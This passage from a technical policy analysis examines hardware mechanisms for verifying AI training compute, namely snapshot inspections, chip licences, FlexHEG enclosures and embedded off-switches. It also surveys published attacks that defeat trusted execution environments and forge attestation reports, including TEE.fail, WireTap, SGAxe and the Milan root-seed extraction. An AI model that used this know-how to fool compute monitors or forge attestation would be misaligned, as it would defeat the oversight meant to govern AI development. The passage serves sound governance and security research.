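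5. The operator has to match each hash to a transcript. The two sides check the transcript on computers they both trust, by repeating parts of the training.

A snapshot of a model's weights can identify its training run because the weights depend almost entirely on the run's settings and data, and an unrelated run would be extremely unlikely to produce the same weights.

Inspectors need to find only one chip with an incriminating snapshot. Suppose that a run uses a share *u* of the operator's chips, and each chip takes *f* snapshots a day on average over a monitoring period of *D* days. The chance that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence is then

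*q = u × (1 − e^(−fD))*

The chance that *n* inspections all miss is *(1 − q)^n*. To catch the run with probability *p*, the verifier therefore needs

*n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)*

In one of Shavit's examples, a run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP takes a year and occupies about 4,000 of an operator's 100,000 H100s. With one snapshot every ten days and a monitoring period of thirty days, *q* is about 3.8 percent, and about 60 inspections over the year would give a 90 percent chance of catching the run. Smaller runs are much harder to find. Shavit estimates that catching runs of 10^25 FLOP anywhere among ten million faster chips would take 232,000 inspections a year and about 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021.

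The calculation covers only chips on the register. Some registered chips would also be exempt, because firmware cannot reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Shavit accepts that, for now, the guarantee would apply only to chips the operator allows the verifier to monitor.

The scheme assumes that the operator is a covert adversary. Shavit says unlimited physical access, which the operator would certainly have, is enough to undermine a chip's attestation and firmware checks. The scheme therefore relies on inspections to catch such attacks, since most of them damage the chip in ways that would be very hard to hide. Inspections would not reveal a secret weakness in the official firmware, and Shavit concedes in a footnote that a chipmaker and an operator might collude to include one.

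Checking the transcripts is also an unsolved problem. Under Shavit's definition, a good protocol lets the verifier check a transcript in at most *J* time, and nobody can produce a false transcript with more than a small chance of passing in less than *F* time. *F* has to be very large, because an operator might use more computing on the forgery than on the original run. No protocol had been proven secure as of 2023, and researchers had already fooled an earlier method for proving who had trained a model.

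### Operating licences

Snapshots and attestation reports do not stop a forbidden run, but a security module on the chip could. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposes adding one to every high-performance data centre AI chip. The module would check that the chip had valid, up-to-date firmware and, where the rules required it, a current operating licence for that particular chip. If either check failed, the module would block the chip from working.

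The manufacturer or a regulator would periodically renew a chip's licence, but could refuse if the owner had obtained the chip illegally or would not take part in a required check. Ansari describes a variant from RAND in which a GPU with an expired licence would drop to 1 percent of its normal performance. Intel already sells a similar system for unlocking processor features.

A licence gives the verifier leverage only if the operator cannot bypass the module, since an operator that can has no need to renew. CNAS therefore suggests introducing the system in stages. Firmware licences could come first, as an extra precaution for exports to places with a high risk of smuggling. The next stage would make tampering evident, which may be enough where inspectors can visit. Later chips would aim to prevent tampering. CNAS estimates that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years of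 development.

The early firmware version would be the weakest. Petrie and Aarne warn that physical interference during start-up can make some chips accept unauthorised firmware. Attackers compromised the original Xbox One in the same way.

### A separate processor in a sealed enclosure

Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees, or FlexHEG, would put the checks in purpose-built hardware. A guarantee processor monitors the accelerator and tests whether its work follows the agreed rules, and a secure enclosure protects the equipment from tampering. The guarantee processor can be small, simple and open to public examination, whereas chipmakers keep the designs of whole accelerators secret.

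In the version that Petrie and Aarne consider most robust, all data and instructions for the accelerator pass through a component called the interlock. The guarantee processor can then monitor what enters and leaves without relying on the accelerator's reports. The interlock can also encrypt outgoing data so that only approved accelerators can read it. One way to add an interlock to existing servers would be to replace their network cards.

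The authors show how such a system could count the compute behind a model when thousands of accelerators share the work:

1. Every accelerator restarts to clear its memory. Its interlock creates a new identity and sets its count to zero.
2. The interlock keeps a running count of the accelerator's operations.
3. Whenever the accelerator sends out data, the interlock attaches a list of all the accelerators whose work could have influenced that data, with a count for each.
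4. The receiving interlock adds any new accelerators to its own list. If an accelerator is on both lists, it keeps the higher count.

The total is the sum of the counts on the list, because a single running total would count some work twice. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If B reported a running total of 3,000, A would add its own 2,000 again and reach 5,000. With separate entries, the list shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which add up to the correct total of 3,000.

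An operator could still present the results of one run as ordinary training data for another. The paper suggests that an auditor could examine incoming data, or the system could delay large amounts of it. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP per run and a three-month wait between runs, an operator would need more than two years to build up 10^27 FLOP.

A tamper-evident enclosure is enough to verify past work, but one meant to enforce a promise about future work has to detect an intrusion and permanently disable the accelerator, for instance with a damaging voltage, before the attacker gets control.

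Sealed equipment is hard to repair. Llama 3's training was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and Meta attributed 78 percent of the unexpected interruptions to hardware. Some faults don't require opening a server, but an enclosure that stays shut for years would probably need spare accelerators inside.

FlexHEG assumes that the operator cannot get into the enclosure without leaving evidence or destroying the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne doubt that this holds against states. They write that "nation-state attackers can likely compromise the best current secure enclosures", although public research suggests that these are very hard to defeat. They cannot say how much each additional device would cost to break. They also warn that a state might help to design the system and introduce a subtle weakness, which would be very hard to rule out. They argue that the system only has to make cheating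 too costly and risky for most actors, with help from random inspections, intelligence work and whistleblowers.

### Off-switches throughout the chip

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small security blocks into the accelerator. Each block would control a simple but essential function, such as addition or data routing, which would stop working without regular permission.

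1. When the chip starts, each block has a usage allowance of zero. It generates a random number, which the chip's owner sends to the licensing authority.
2. The authority signs a licence for that number with its secret key.
3. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance. As in attestation, the random number prevents reuse.
4. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. When it reaches zero, the block stops working.

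An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks on every chip without damaging the circuits beside them, whereas attackers normally need to find only one weakness. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5 percent of the 80 billion transistors in an H100.

In the main design, the chip contains no secret worth stealing, because the blocks need only a public key to check signatures. The important secret is the authority's signing key. Anyone who stole it could license every chip that accepts its signatures, which would be a class break like the leak of the HDCP master key. Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to sign together and using different keys for different batches of chips.

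The design assumes that the operator cannot afford to alter thousands of circuits on each of more than 10,000 chips. Petrie's main adversary is a secret, non-state project with a budget of about a billion dollars. The paper treats a state with physical access as a more ambitious case, since a state may have a role in making the chips or know of unpublished weaknesses in the cryptography. Ansari questions whether 40,000 transistors are enough for each block, because protection against power measurements and deliberate faults takes space.

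The off-switch would be well suited to disabling smuggled chips, which would stop working wherever they were once their allowances ran out. But a verifier would learn very little from it about a training run, because a licence allows the chip to work but doesn't specify the task. Petrie leaves licences for particular workloads, and records of what the chip computed, to future research.

### How close the proposals are, and what they assume

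Ansari rates physical inspection as deployable now, but puts workload attestation good enough for a treaty, proof of training, FlexHEG and off-switches in the category "requires R&D", meaning plausible but without working prototypes. This rating is slightly too harsh on FlexHEG, because Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures power use, though it is far from the full design.

Replacing existing hardware would add years. Petrie and Aarne hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, before companies finished building the next wave of data centres. But they estimated that accelerators with built-in FlexHEG hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development. Even if manufacturers had started when the report appeared in April 2025, the older accelerators would not be displaced until the end of 2028 at the earliest. Retrofitted equipment could arrive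 sooner.

The proposals broadly agree that existing protections may not stop a state. O'Gara and colleagues list protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, as an open problem. There is more disagreement about whether a state could break chips in large numbers. Ansari considers altering thousands of chips one by one economically implausible, and regards a hidden weakness introduced during design or manufacture as the more serious threat. Petrie and Aarne can imagine a state openly abandoning a treaty, then assigning thousands of experts to the task and developing a systematic process. The answer depends on the cost of breaking each additional chip, and neither work gives a figure for it.

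The table compares what each proposal has to assume. Where a proposal has no separate enclosure, the second column refers to the chip and its packaging.

| Proposal | Keys stay secret | The enclosure stays intact | The location is known | All chips are declared | The vendor is honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload attestation in TEEs | Yes; a stolen attestation key can sign false reports | Yes; the operator must leave the hardware alone | Only if the rules depend on it | Yes, for any claim about total compute | Yes; the vendor certifies the keys and signs the firmware |
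| Shavit's snapshots | Yes, if chips send signed hashes; less so if inspectors read them directly | No, but tampering must leave traces | Yes; inspectors must be able to reach the chosen chip | Yes; inspectors choose from the register | Yes; the vendor signs the logging firmware |
| Operating licences | Yes, above all the key that issues licences | Yes, around the security module | Only if the licence depends on it | Not for chips with the module; other chips need tracking | Yes |
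| FlexHEG | Yes, in every guarantee processor | Yes; at a minimum, tampering must leave traces | Yes, if inspectors must examine the enclosure | Yes, for any claim about total compute | Partly; open designs and several manufacturers reduce the reliance on one vendor |
| Embedded off-switches | Yes, for the authority's signing key; the main design keeps no secret on the chip | Most of the blocks must survive | No | Not for chips with the blocks; older chips need tracking | Yes, though auditors can take apart a sample of chips |

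## Physical access, which chip makers left out of scope

Neither Ansari nor Petrie and Aarne could say what it would cost to break each additional chip. In the autumn of 2025, two groups of university researchers partly answered this for server processors. They defeated Intel's and AMD's TEEs in three separate attacks, each requiring about $1,000 of equipment or less. All three attacks targeted the memory bus, the wiring that carries data between a processor and its memory chips, so the attacker needed physical access to the server.

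The processors matter to an AI verifier because they pass along the accelerators' attestation reports, even though the accelerators do most of the training computation.

### Why servers use deterministic encryption

A processor keeps most of its data in separate memory chips, so a TEE has to encrypt whatever leaves the processor. The original SGX, on personal computers, encrypted each block of data using a secret key, the block's address and a counter that changed with every write, so the same data looked different each time the processor stored it.

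The processor had no room for all these counters, so most of them sat in ordinary memory, where an attacker could replace them. In a replay attack, someone puts back an old block with its old counter, for instance to restore an account balance from before a payment. SGX arranged the counters in a tree to detect this. Each counter protected several others below it, and the top level stayed on the chip, where nobody outside could change it.

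The tree worked well for small amounts of memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues), which describes the third attack, explains that Intel changed the design to increase the memory it could encrypt from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte, about 2,000 times as much. Johnson and colleagues describe two ways to enlarge the tree. Storing more counters on the chip would have increased the protected memory only in proportion, so a terabyte would have needed about 2,000 times the on-chip storage. Adding a level to the tree would have multiplied the protected memory by eight, so a terabyte would have needed four more levels, since three would have multiplied it by only 512 and four by 4,096. The tree slowed large workloads because the processor may have to fetch something else at each level before it can trust the data.

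Intel gave up both the tree and the counters. Its server chips use a standard method called AES-XTS, which takes only the key, the address and the data:

*Client SGX: ciphertext = E(key, address, counter, data)*

*Server chips: ciphertext = E(key, address, data)*

Here *E* is the encryption function and the ciphertext is its output. The second kind of encryption is deterministic, meaning that the same data at the same address gives the same ciphertext as long as the key stays the same. AMD confirms that this is also true of its SEV technology.

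Someone who watches the memory bus sees only encrypted data, but can tell when a value stays the same, changes, or returns to what it was. That may be enough to work out a value that has only a few possibilities. For example, if a hospital's program keeps a yes-or-no entry at a fixed address, an observer who learns which ciphertext means "yes" can read the entry from then on. Patterns like these can also reveal a cryptographic key while a program is using it.

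Intel (2026) compares the collected ciphertexts to a dictionary and suggests that programmers mix random values into sensitive data. Mixing them in once just makes the dictionary longer. Changing them at every write protects the data better but uses more memory.

Better encryption of the data would not hide which parts of memory a program uses. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) showed that memory addresses travel unencrypted, so an observer could follow a program's memory use in detail without reading any of the contents.

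Intel has published tables of what each design should prevent. They differ only on physical attacks:

| Attack | SGX on personal computers | SGX on servers | Servers with optional integrity checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software reads, alters or replays protected memory | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented |
| Someone with physical access reads it | Prevented | Prevented only if the attacker sees each ciphertext once | Prevented only if the attacker sees each ciphertext once |
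| Someone with physical access alters it | Prevented | Not prevented | Partly prevented |
| Someone with physical access replays old contents | Prevented | Not prevented | Not prevented |

The optional checks, which only some Intel chips support, store a short check value with each piece of data. The check values take space that the memory would otherwise use to correct random errors, so the customer gives up some reliability. They cannot prevent replay, because an attacker who restores old data can restore its old check value too, and the two still match.

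### Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail

Battering RAM was the cheapest of the three attacks. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham used a device that cost less than 50 euros to extract sensitive data from servers protected by Intel SGX and AMD's SEV. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the attack affects servers with DDR4 memory, an older type, and that it can also corrupt protected memory or replay its earlier contents.

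The attack defeated a safeguard that Intel had introduced when it removed the tree. Before the firmware enables SGX, it checks that no two addresses lead to the same place in memory, since software could use such a pair to get around the chip's access controls. The check works only if the way addresses map to memory stays the same after start-up, and Battering RAM showed that someone with access to the hardware can change it later. The same team had already broken AMD's protections in 2024 with an attack called BadRAM, which needed $10 of equipment, according to SecurityWeek. Battering RAM got past the software fixes that Intel and AMD had made in response.

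WireTap, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, also affected SGX on DDR4 servers. The attack costs about $1,000, according to a second article in The Hacker News (2025). The researchers obtained an attestation key from a machine that still had fully trusted status. Anyone with such a key can run a program outside SGX, read all its data, and send a verifier a signed report that the program is inside SGX. The researchers examined four blockchain projects that relied on SGX and found that an attacker could disclose confidential transactions or collect unearned rewards.

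According to the researchers, WireTap mainly breaks secrecy and Battering RAM mainly breaks integrity. Together, the two attacks exploited both protections Intel had given up in the server design.

Both earlier attacks were limited to DDR4. In October 2025, Chuang and colleagues published TEE.fail, an attack on DDR5, the memory in current servers. Intel's security notice, *TEE.fail* (2025), lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 as affected. The researchers also broke SEV-SNP on AMD's Zen 5 server chips, and concluded that their results affected nearly every server TEE on sale.

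The Intel machine in their demonstration had every security update, and Intel's attestation service rated it "UpToDate", the status that verifiers look for. They extracted its key for certifying attestation keys, which is one step closer to Intel's root certificate than the key WireTap obtained. They could then create their own attestation keys and sign any SGX or TDX report they liked, on any computer. A verifier who checked the signatures, certificates and firmware version would have found nothing wrong.

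On AMD's chips, Chuang and colleagues took signing keys from a program running inside a confidential virtual machine. AMD had recently added a feature that hides the virtual machine's ciphertext from the software around it, but it did not protect against someone watching the bus. The attack therefore exposed customers' secrets on both brands, but Intel's were the only chips from which the researchers reported taking a key that could forge attestation. Unmitigated Risk, by contrast, lists TEE.fail as having extracted attestation keys from both.

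They also tried the attack on services in use. BuilderNet, which helps assemble blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, handles millions of dollars a month and relies on TDX to keep its operators honest. A malicious operator could have extracted its secrets and traded ahead of its users without detection. Another network, Secret, gave every participating machine the same master key. The researchers could obtain the key that protected the whole network by breaking into the SGX enclave on one machine, a class break like the one DVDs suffered. They did not need to forge an attestation report.

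The low price of the equipment surprised people more than the method did. An earlier estimate, based on work by Lee and colleagues, put the equipment for such an attack at around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues call that a vast overestimate, and write that hobbyists could do it for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment. Their figure doesn't include the skill and time of the researchers who developed the attack, though someone repeating it would need less of both. Still, Microsoft had set out to make modifying a games console cost more than about $600, and the equipment for stealing an attestation key from a data centre processor cost little more than that.

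### "Out of scope"

Intel and AMD both declined to treat these attacks as flaws in their products. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), AMD places Battering RAM "outside the scope of the published threat model for SEV-SNP". In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), its response to TEE.fail, AMD says that "physical vector attacks are out of scope". AMD plans no mitigations for either attack.

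According to The Hacker News, Intel responded to WireTap by saying that its memory encryption offers "no integrity or anti-replay protection against attackers with physical capabilities". Intel therefore did not plan to list the attack in the CVE catalogue, the public register of security flaws. After TEE.fail, Intel said the new research "does not change Intel's previous out of scope statement".

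An update could not have solved the problem. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel indicated that no change to the microcode, the updatable instructions inside a processor, could alter the memory encryption engine in current chips. In *TEE Anchor*, a proposal from the Japanese company Acompany, Sakurai (2026) agrees that a fix requires new hardware but doubts that waiting for it is realistic, because the client version of SGX resisted these attacks and Intel has already discontinued it, partly for performance reasons.

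The companies had made this exclusion years before WireTap. Johnson and colleagues published their comparison of client and server SGX in March 2021, more than four years earlier. In the same year, AMD engineer Singh presented slides that described SEV-SNP as preventing only "offline" physical attacks, such as a cold-boot attack, in which someone restarts or switches off a machine and reads what remains in its memory. Deterministic encryption protects well against this because the attacker sees each ciphertext only once. Documentation on Rust Digger for a SEV software library also marks cold-boot attacks as covered, but not interference with the memory bus while a virtual machine is running.

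Some of the vendors' other writing was less careful. In a general white paper on memory encryption, AMD promised strong protection against "DRAM interface snooping", which sounds very much like watching the memory bus, and recommended full encryption where physical attacks were a concern. When Intel introduced its memory encryption for business computers, it pointed out that small sites away from the main data centre lack guards and hardened walls. Neither passage was a promise about SGX, TDX or SEV-SNP, but a customer could easily have concluded from them that encrypted memory would make up for weak physical security.

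Of the chip makers' customers, blockchain projects stretched the threat model furthest. Chuang and colleagues explain that many of these networks let anyone join from anywhere if their machine passes attestation. The projects used TEEs to avoid trusting whoever ran each machine, but the chip makers relied on that same person for physical security. Some projects argued in defense that physical attacks needed expensive equipment and a carefully controlled laboratory. That was reasonable when the best-known cost estimate was $170,000, but neither Intel nor AMD had offered security on that basis.

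The vendors' position is consistent, and the mismatch is mostly the fault of buyers who bought a product for a purpose its makers had excluded. Relying on a standard server's attestation to hold up against the server's owner would repeat that mistake in AI verification.

A vendor may still fix an attack that its threat model excludes. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another attack on SEV-SNP that requires physical access and falls outside the threat model. AMD released firmware updates for it in December 2025 as an extra precaution. A verifier might therefore get fixes for physical attacks that firmware can block, but could not count on them and would have no claim against a vendor that refused.

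### When the guards work for the operator

After WireTap, Intel advised running servers in secure premises and choosing cloud providers with independent physical security. This is sound advice for an ordinary cloud customer. Sakurai reasons that these attacks require physical access to the machine, so a well-guarded data centre offers real protection even though its chips have the same weakness as everyone else's.

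An intruder would have to get into the building, find the right server among thousands and work on it unnoticed. A rogue employee can get in more easily but still has to avoid cameras, access records and colleagues. KU Leuven names maintenance staff and large-scale government surveillance as possible routes to a server, so guards do not remove the danger completely. But the cloud company wants to catch the culprit because it would lose customers otherwise, and it can search staff, require them to work in pairs and dismiss anyone who breaks the rules.

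All of these precautions depend on the company wanting to enforce them. In AI verification, the operator is the company or government that employs the guards, and it may be the one attacking the servers. It can open any machine it chooses and send witnesses home. Good security would even help it, because the fences and access controls that keep out thieves would also keep out anyone who might report what was happening inside.

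Since TEE.fail, several blockchain projects have started to check that a machine is in a known data centre. Sakurai proposes that an organisation sign a certificate for each of its processors, so that a verifier can tell which organisation manages the machine behind a report. He explicitly leaves out attackers with physical access to the organisation's machines, and makes the organisation responsible for its premises. A bank that rents servers from a large cloud company can accept that exclusion. For an AI verifier, the operator is the possible attacker, and the certificate would only confirm that the machine belongs to the operator, which the verifier already knew.

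The attacks also weaken one of the arguments for random inspections. Shavit's scheme can tolerate a weak chip because most physical attacks damage the chip in ways that are very hard to hide. But an attack on the memory bus doesn't alter the processor, and KU Leuven warns that someone with access to the motherboard can carry out Battering RAM without leaving a trace. An inspector who examined only the chip afterwards would probably find nothing. Inspectors who arrived during an attack might notice something, and seals or cameras under the verifier's control might record that somebody had opened the server.

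How much all this helps an operator depends on how many servers it has to attack. Intel's certificate for each machine identifies its processor. A single stolen key could sign many false reports, but a careful verifier would notice if 2,000 servers reported the same processor. The operator might then have to extract a key from every server involved in the forbidden run. It could reuse the same equipment, so most of the extra cost would be labour, for which none of the researchers gives a figure. If one technician could finish one server a day, ten technicians would need 200 working days for 2,000 servers. A state could manage this, but a private company would have more trouble, mainly because ten technicians would know about it.

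The 2025 results therefore change the threat from firms that want to cut corners more than the threat from states, for which cost was never much of an obstacle. Before, one could argue that such a firm would stick to software attacks because hardware attacks were too expensive. Now any company that trains large models can afford the equipment, so the remaining deterrents are the skill required and the risk that an employee reveals the attack.

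### Hardware security modules

Some devices do defend against people with physical access. Banks keep the keys for card payments in hardware security modules, which are small sealed computers that erase their keys when they detect an intrusion. A typical module has a mesh of fine wires around its electronics and a battery that keeps the intrusion sensors working when the power is off. FIPS 140, the American standard for these devices, has four security levels. A module at level 3 must erase its keys when somebody opens a cover, and a module at level 4 must be very likely to detect an attempt to break in from any direction.

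A module of this sort encloses the processor, the memory and the wiring between them, so an attacker would have to get through the enclosure to reach the memory bus. The design suits payment keys very well because they take up little space and the module can erase them instantly. The bank normally has a secure backup, so erasing them on a false alarm causes inconvenience but no lasting loss. The module also does too little computing to produce much heat.

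AI accelerators differ from payment modules in nearly all these respects. An H100 can draw 700 watts, almost all of which becomes heat, and a wrapping that detects drilling also makes that heat harder to remove. Accelerators also need fast connections to thousands of others. Every cable or cooling pipe that passes through the enclosure complicates the alarm system and gives an attacker a possible point of entry.

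Tamper-responding servers would be as awkward to repair as FlexHEG hardware, since opening one would trigger the tamper response. If a jolt or a change in temperature triggered it by mistake, the owner could lose the use of very expensive equipment in the middle of a training run. Most buyers have little reason to accept these drawbacks, because they either own the accelerators or rent them from a company they already trust to guard the building. They would be paying for protection against themselves or their own supplier.

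Accelerators have one physical advantage over server processors. The H100's working memory is in the same package as its processor, so it has no exposed memory bus like the ones researchers attacked in 2025. This makes the memory harder to reach, but it doesn't protect the server processor next to the H100. Chuang and colleagues also passed an Nvidia attestation check by using a report from a different computer.

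FlexHEG's secure enclosure is in effect an attempt to build a hardware security module large enough to hold accelerators. It would face all the engineering problems above and a more determined attacker. A bank buys such a module to protect itself from thieves and dishonest staff, so it wants the tamper detection to work. An AI operator could buy several enclosures and take them apart until it found a way in.

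A cheaper compromise would put only the attestation key inside a tamper-responding module. This would address the worst result of WireTap and TEE.fail, because Intel's keys were vulnerable only while they passed through ordinary memory. It would not protect the program being attested. Battering RAM could alter protected memory after start-up, so the operator might still change a program after a secure key had signed an accurate report about it.

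## Forged reports: leaked keys, firmware and updates

An operator has to open its servers to attack the memory bus, but researchers have also forged attestation reports, and undermined accurate ones, with software alone. Chip makers have a harder time dismissing the software attacks, because they sell SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP as protection against the host's software.

An attestation can be trusted only while the key that signs it stays secret. TEE.fail showed that someone who has extracted a key can sign reports on any computer, and that these signatures are as valid as the chip's own.

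The verifier's other checks don't catch the forgery. The forger can attach the vendor's genuine certificates, insert the random number the verifier just sent, copy the measurements from the list of approved software, and claim to have the latest firmware. A forged report may even look better than an honest one, since honest operators sometimes fall behind on updates.

### SGAxe

*CacheOut* (Van Schaik, Minkin and colleagues, 2020) describes a flaw that made many Intel processors leak data between programs, including data inside Intel SGX. In an attack called SGAxe, the researchers used this flaw to extract attestation keys from a fully updated machine that Intel considered trusted. Intel's own attestation service then accepted reports they had forged.

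The researchers also set up a Twitter bot that signed a report for anyone who asked, even someone without an SGX machine. According to their later talk, *CacheOut and SGAxe*, it signed more than 100 reports within two hours. To prevent abuse, they used the same developer identity in all these reports.

The talk uses the messaging app Signal to show what a less scrupulous person could do with a stolen key. Signal backed up users' contacts on its servers and used SGX to limit how often anyone could guess a user's PIN. Several servers held copies of the secret data and would share it with a new server that passed attestation. An ordinary program with the stolen key could pose as one of these servers and receive the data. The attacker would need access to Signal's internal network, so the most likely attackers would be an insider, a hacker or a government that could compel Signal to cooperate.

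Such an attack would be hard to trace. SGAxe was very unlikely to leave anything in ordinary logs. SGX also had an anonymous mode, in which a signature showed that it came from a genuine Intel chip but not which one. Intel's newer certificates identify the processor.

Intel responded with a microcode update and a process called TCB recovery, which invalidates the old attestation keys and gives updated machines new ones (The Hacker News, 2020). Intel had also revoked the keys exposed by the 2018 Foreshadow attack, but SGAxe extracted new ones two years later.

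Although the researchers announced the leak themselves, the key remained trusted for a month after they published, because users first had to update the BIOS, the start-up software on their motherboards. As with leaked Blu-ray keys, nobody can revoke a key without knowing that it has leaked, and an operator that had secretly extracted one would not announce the leak.

### How AMD ties keys to firmware versions

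New keys help little if an attacker can reinstall the old firmware and extract a key that still works. AMD's early SEV chips had this problem. Each chip signed its reports with one key that never changed, and the firmware version was just an entry in the report. An attacker could reinstall a vulnerable version, extract the key and sign reports that claimed any version.

AMD designed SEV-SNP to prevent this. Each chip has a secret root seed in its fuses, which its permanent boot ROM hashes repeatedly at start-up. The older the firmware, the more times it hashes. The firmware receives only the result, from which the chip derives its attestation key. Version numbers run from 0 to 255, so for a single piece of firmware the rule is roughly:

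*secret for version v = the root seed, hashed 255 − v times*

The secret for version 10 is the seed hashed 245 times, and the secret for version 11 is the seed hashed 244 times. Anyone with the version 11 secret can hash it once more to get the version 10 secret. Getting the version 11 secret from the version 10 secret would mean reversing the hash function, which nobody can feasibly do. A real chip repeats the process for three layers of updatable software, each with its own version number.

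If an attacker compromises firmware version 10, AMD can release version 11 and verifiers can stop accepting anything older. The attacker may still have the old firmware and its key, but cannot use them to sign as version 11. AMD can recover this way from any number of compromised versions, as long as the root seed stays secret.

### The Milan root seed

In May 2026, Shen and Qin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences reported in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* that they had used only software to recover the root seed from AMD's EPYC Milan server processors, the first generation to support SEV-SNP. They assumed that the attacker fully controlled the host and could change its stored firmware, as a server's administrator normally can through its remote management system.

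Shen and Qin's first attack, MilanLaunchy, let them run their own code on the secure processor, the part of the chip that produces attestation reports. It used a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021 without technical details. The flaw is in the boot ROM, so AMD cannot remove it from existing chips, and the owner of a Milan server can always reinstall the old firmware that exposes it. AMD responded in 2021 by releasing new firmware with a higher version number. They found that this was effective against MilanLaunchy when used on its own, because the attacker could obtain only the secret for the oldest version.

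Their second attack, BadFuse, recovered the root seed. The design depended on keeping the seed from any code loaded after the boot ROM. AMD had blocked software from reading the seed after start-up but had not fully protected the fuses that held it. With the seed, the researchers could derive the secret for every version and sign valid reports for any firmware, including firmware that AMD had not yet released.

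Other researchers had already extracted these secrets in 2021 by disturbing the chip's power supply. Their attack required physical access, which AMD's threat model excludes. SEV-SNP is supposed to stop a malicious administrator who has only software access.

Shen and Qin reported MilanLaunchy to AMD on 6 January 2026. AMD first asked them to keep it confidential until 24 February, then until 12 May, because it also affected some Threadripper PRO workstation processors. They reported BadFuse on 8 April. AMD replied on 29 April that its internal expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary on this ticket", since BadFuse depended on MilanLaunchy, which used a flaw AMD had already disclosed.

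AMD followed with a public notice on 12 May, *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), which calls MilanLaunchy "a legacy attack that was previously mitigated in 2021". The notice says the attack is impossible on Milan firmware released since then, and doesn't mention the root seed.

AMD dismissed the second attack, BadFuse, on the grounds that it had already dealt with the first. That answer is reasonable for an owner who wants to keep the new firmware, but it doesn't work for a customer who distrusts the owner. The 2021 remedy protected that customer only because old firmware could not sign as new firmware, and BadFuse removes that obstacle.

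Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan, and AMD's later Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors have an extra check that blocks MilanLaunchy. Each chip also has its own seed, so an operator would have to attack every server whose reports it wanted to forge, though it would not need technicians to open the servers.

The damage to an affected Milan chip is permanent because AMD cannot replace the seed in its fuses, and every key for future firmware would derive from that seed. Intel, by contrast, could issue new keys after SGAxe. Shen and Qin recommend better protection for the fuses in new designs. They also suggest making the key depend on the firmware's contents as well as its version number, so that altered firmware would produce the wrong key. AMD would then lose some flexibility, such as being able to issue several firmware releases under one version number.

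### Fabricked and StackWarp

A verifier can also be deceived while the attestation key stays inside the chip, as in two other attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP, both published in 2026.

*FABRICKED*, by Schlüter, Wech and Shinde of ETH Zurich, describes an attack in which a genuine chip signed a false measurement. The attacker was assumed to control the hypervisor and the motherboard's firmware, both of which AMD's threat model treats as untrusted, but never touched the hardware. The firmware sets some of the routes by which data moves around the processor, and AMD's secure processor failed to check that these settings were locked before it set up SEV-SNP. A malicious host could use this to read and change the memory of a confidential virtual machine.

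The host could also start an altered virtual machine and have the secure processor report the measurement of the approved one. This worked every time in the researchers' tests. The verifier would receive a report from the right chip and signed with the right key, but describing software that was not running. The researchers could also turn on a debugging mode in a running virtual machine, and the machine could not detect the change.

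They didn't test Intel's equivalent checks, because Intel does not document them well enough. They mention that Google's reviewers of Intel TDX considered malicious motherboard firmware and found no weakness, but also complained about the lack of documentation and source code. Intel's chips may be safer in this respect, or just harder for outsiders to examine.

*StackWarp*, by Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues at CISPA, a German security research centre, describes an attack that leaves the measurement accurate but changes what the program does afterwards. A running program uses a number called the stack pointer to keep track of its place in working memory. The researchers found that a malicious host could corrupt this number inside a confidential virtual machine by changing an internal processor setting. The attack works only if the processor lets two tasks share a core, a common feature that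 improves performance.

According to *StackWarp* (Theobald, 2026), CISPA's own account of the work, the attack could skip password checks, expose cryptographic keys and eventually take over the whole virtual machine. The attestation report would still correctly describe the software the machine had loaded. A single attestation at start-up, which is Nvidia's usual practice, would therefore miss the attack.

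AMD fixed both flaws before they became public. The dates and products in this table come from AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) for Fabricked and *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* for StackWarp.

| | Fabricked | StackWarp |
|---|---|---|
| Main server processors affected | EPYC 7003, 8004, 9004 and 9005 | EPYC 7003, 8004, 9004 and 9005 |
| Type of fix | Firmware | Microcode, alone or as part of a firmware package |
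| Fixes released | 26 November to 15 December 2025 | Microcode on 14 July 2025; firmware packages from June to December 2025 |
| AMD's public notice | 14 April 2026 | 15 January 2026 |
| AMD's severity score, out of 10 | 5.9 | 3.2 or 4.6, depending on the version of the scale |

The sources disagree slightly about which products are affected. Theobald says StackWarp affects all AMD processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5, but AMD lists the EPYC 7001 and 7002, from the first two Zen generations, as unaffected, probably because SEV-SNP only arrived with the 7003. AMD's summary of Fabricked mentions only "some Zen 5-based products", although the same notice lists fixes for older ones.

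The severity scores are modest partly because the attacker needs administrator privileges. At most companies that requirement is a barrier to attackers, but an AI operator already has those privileges on all its machines.

### When the operator decides whether to patch

Patching normally works because the person who installs the patch wants it. A cloud company may be slow or careless, but it doesn't benefit from a security hole in its own servers. An operator under inspection might benefit from one, and it chooses which firmware its machines run, when they restart and whether to reinstall an old version. It can also keep a few unpatched machines in case they become useful.

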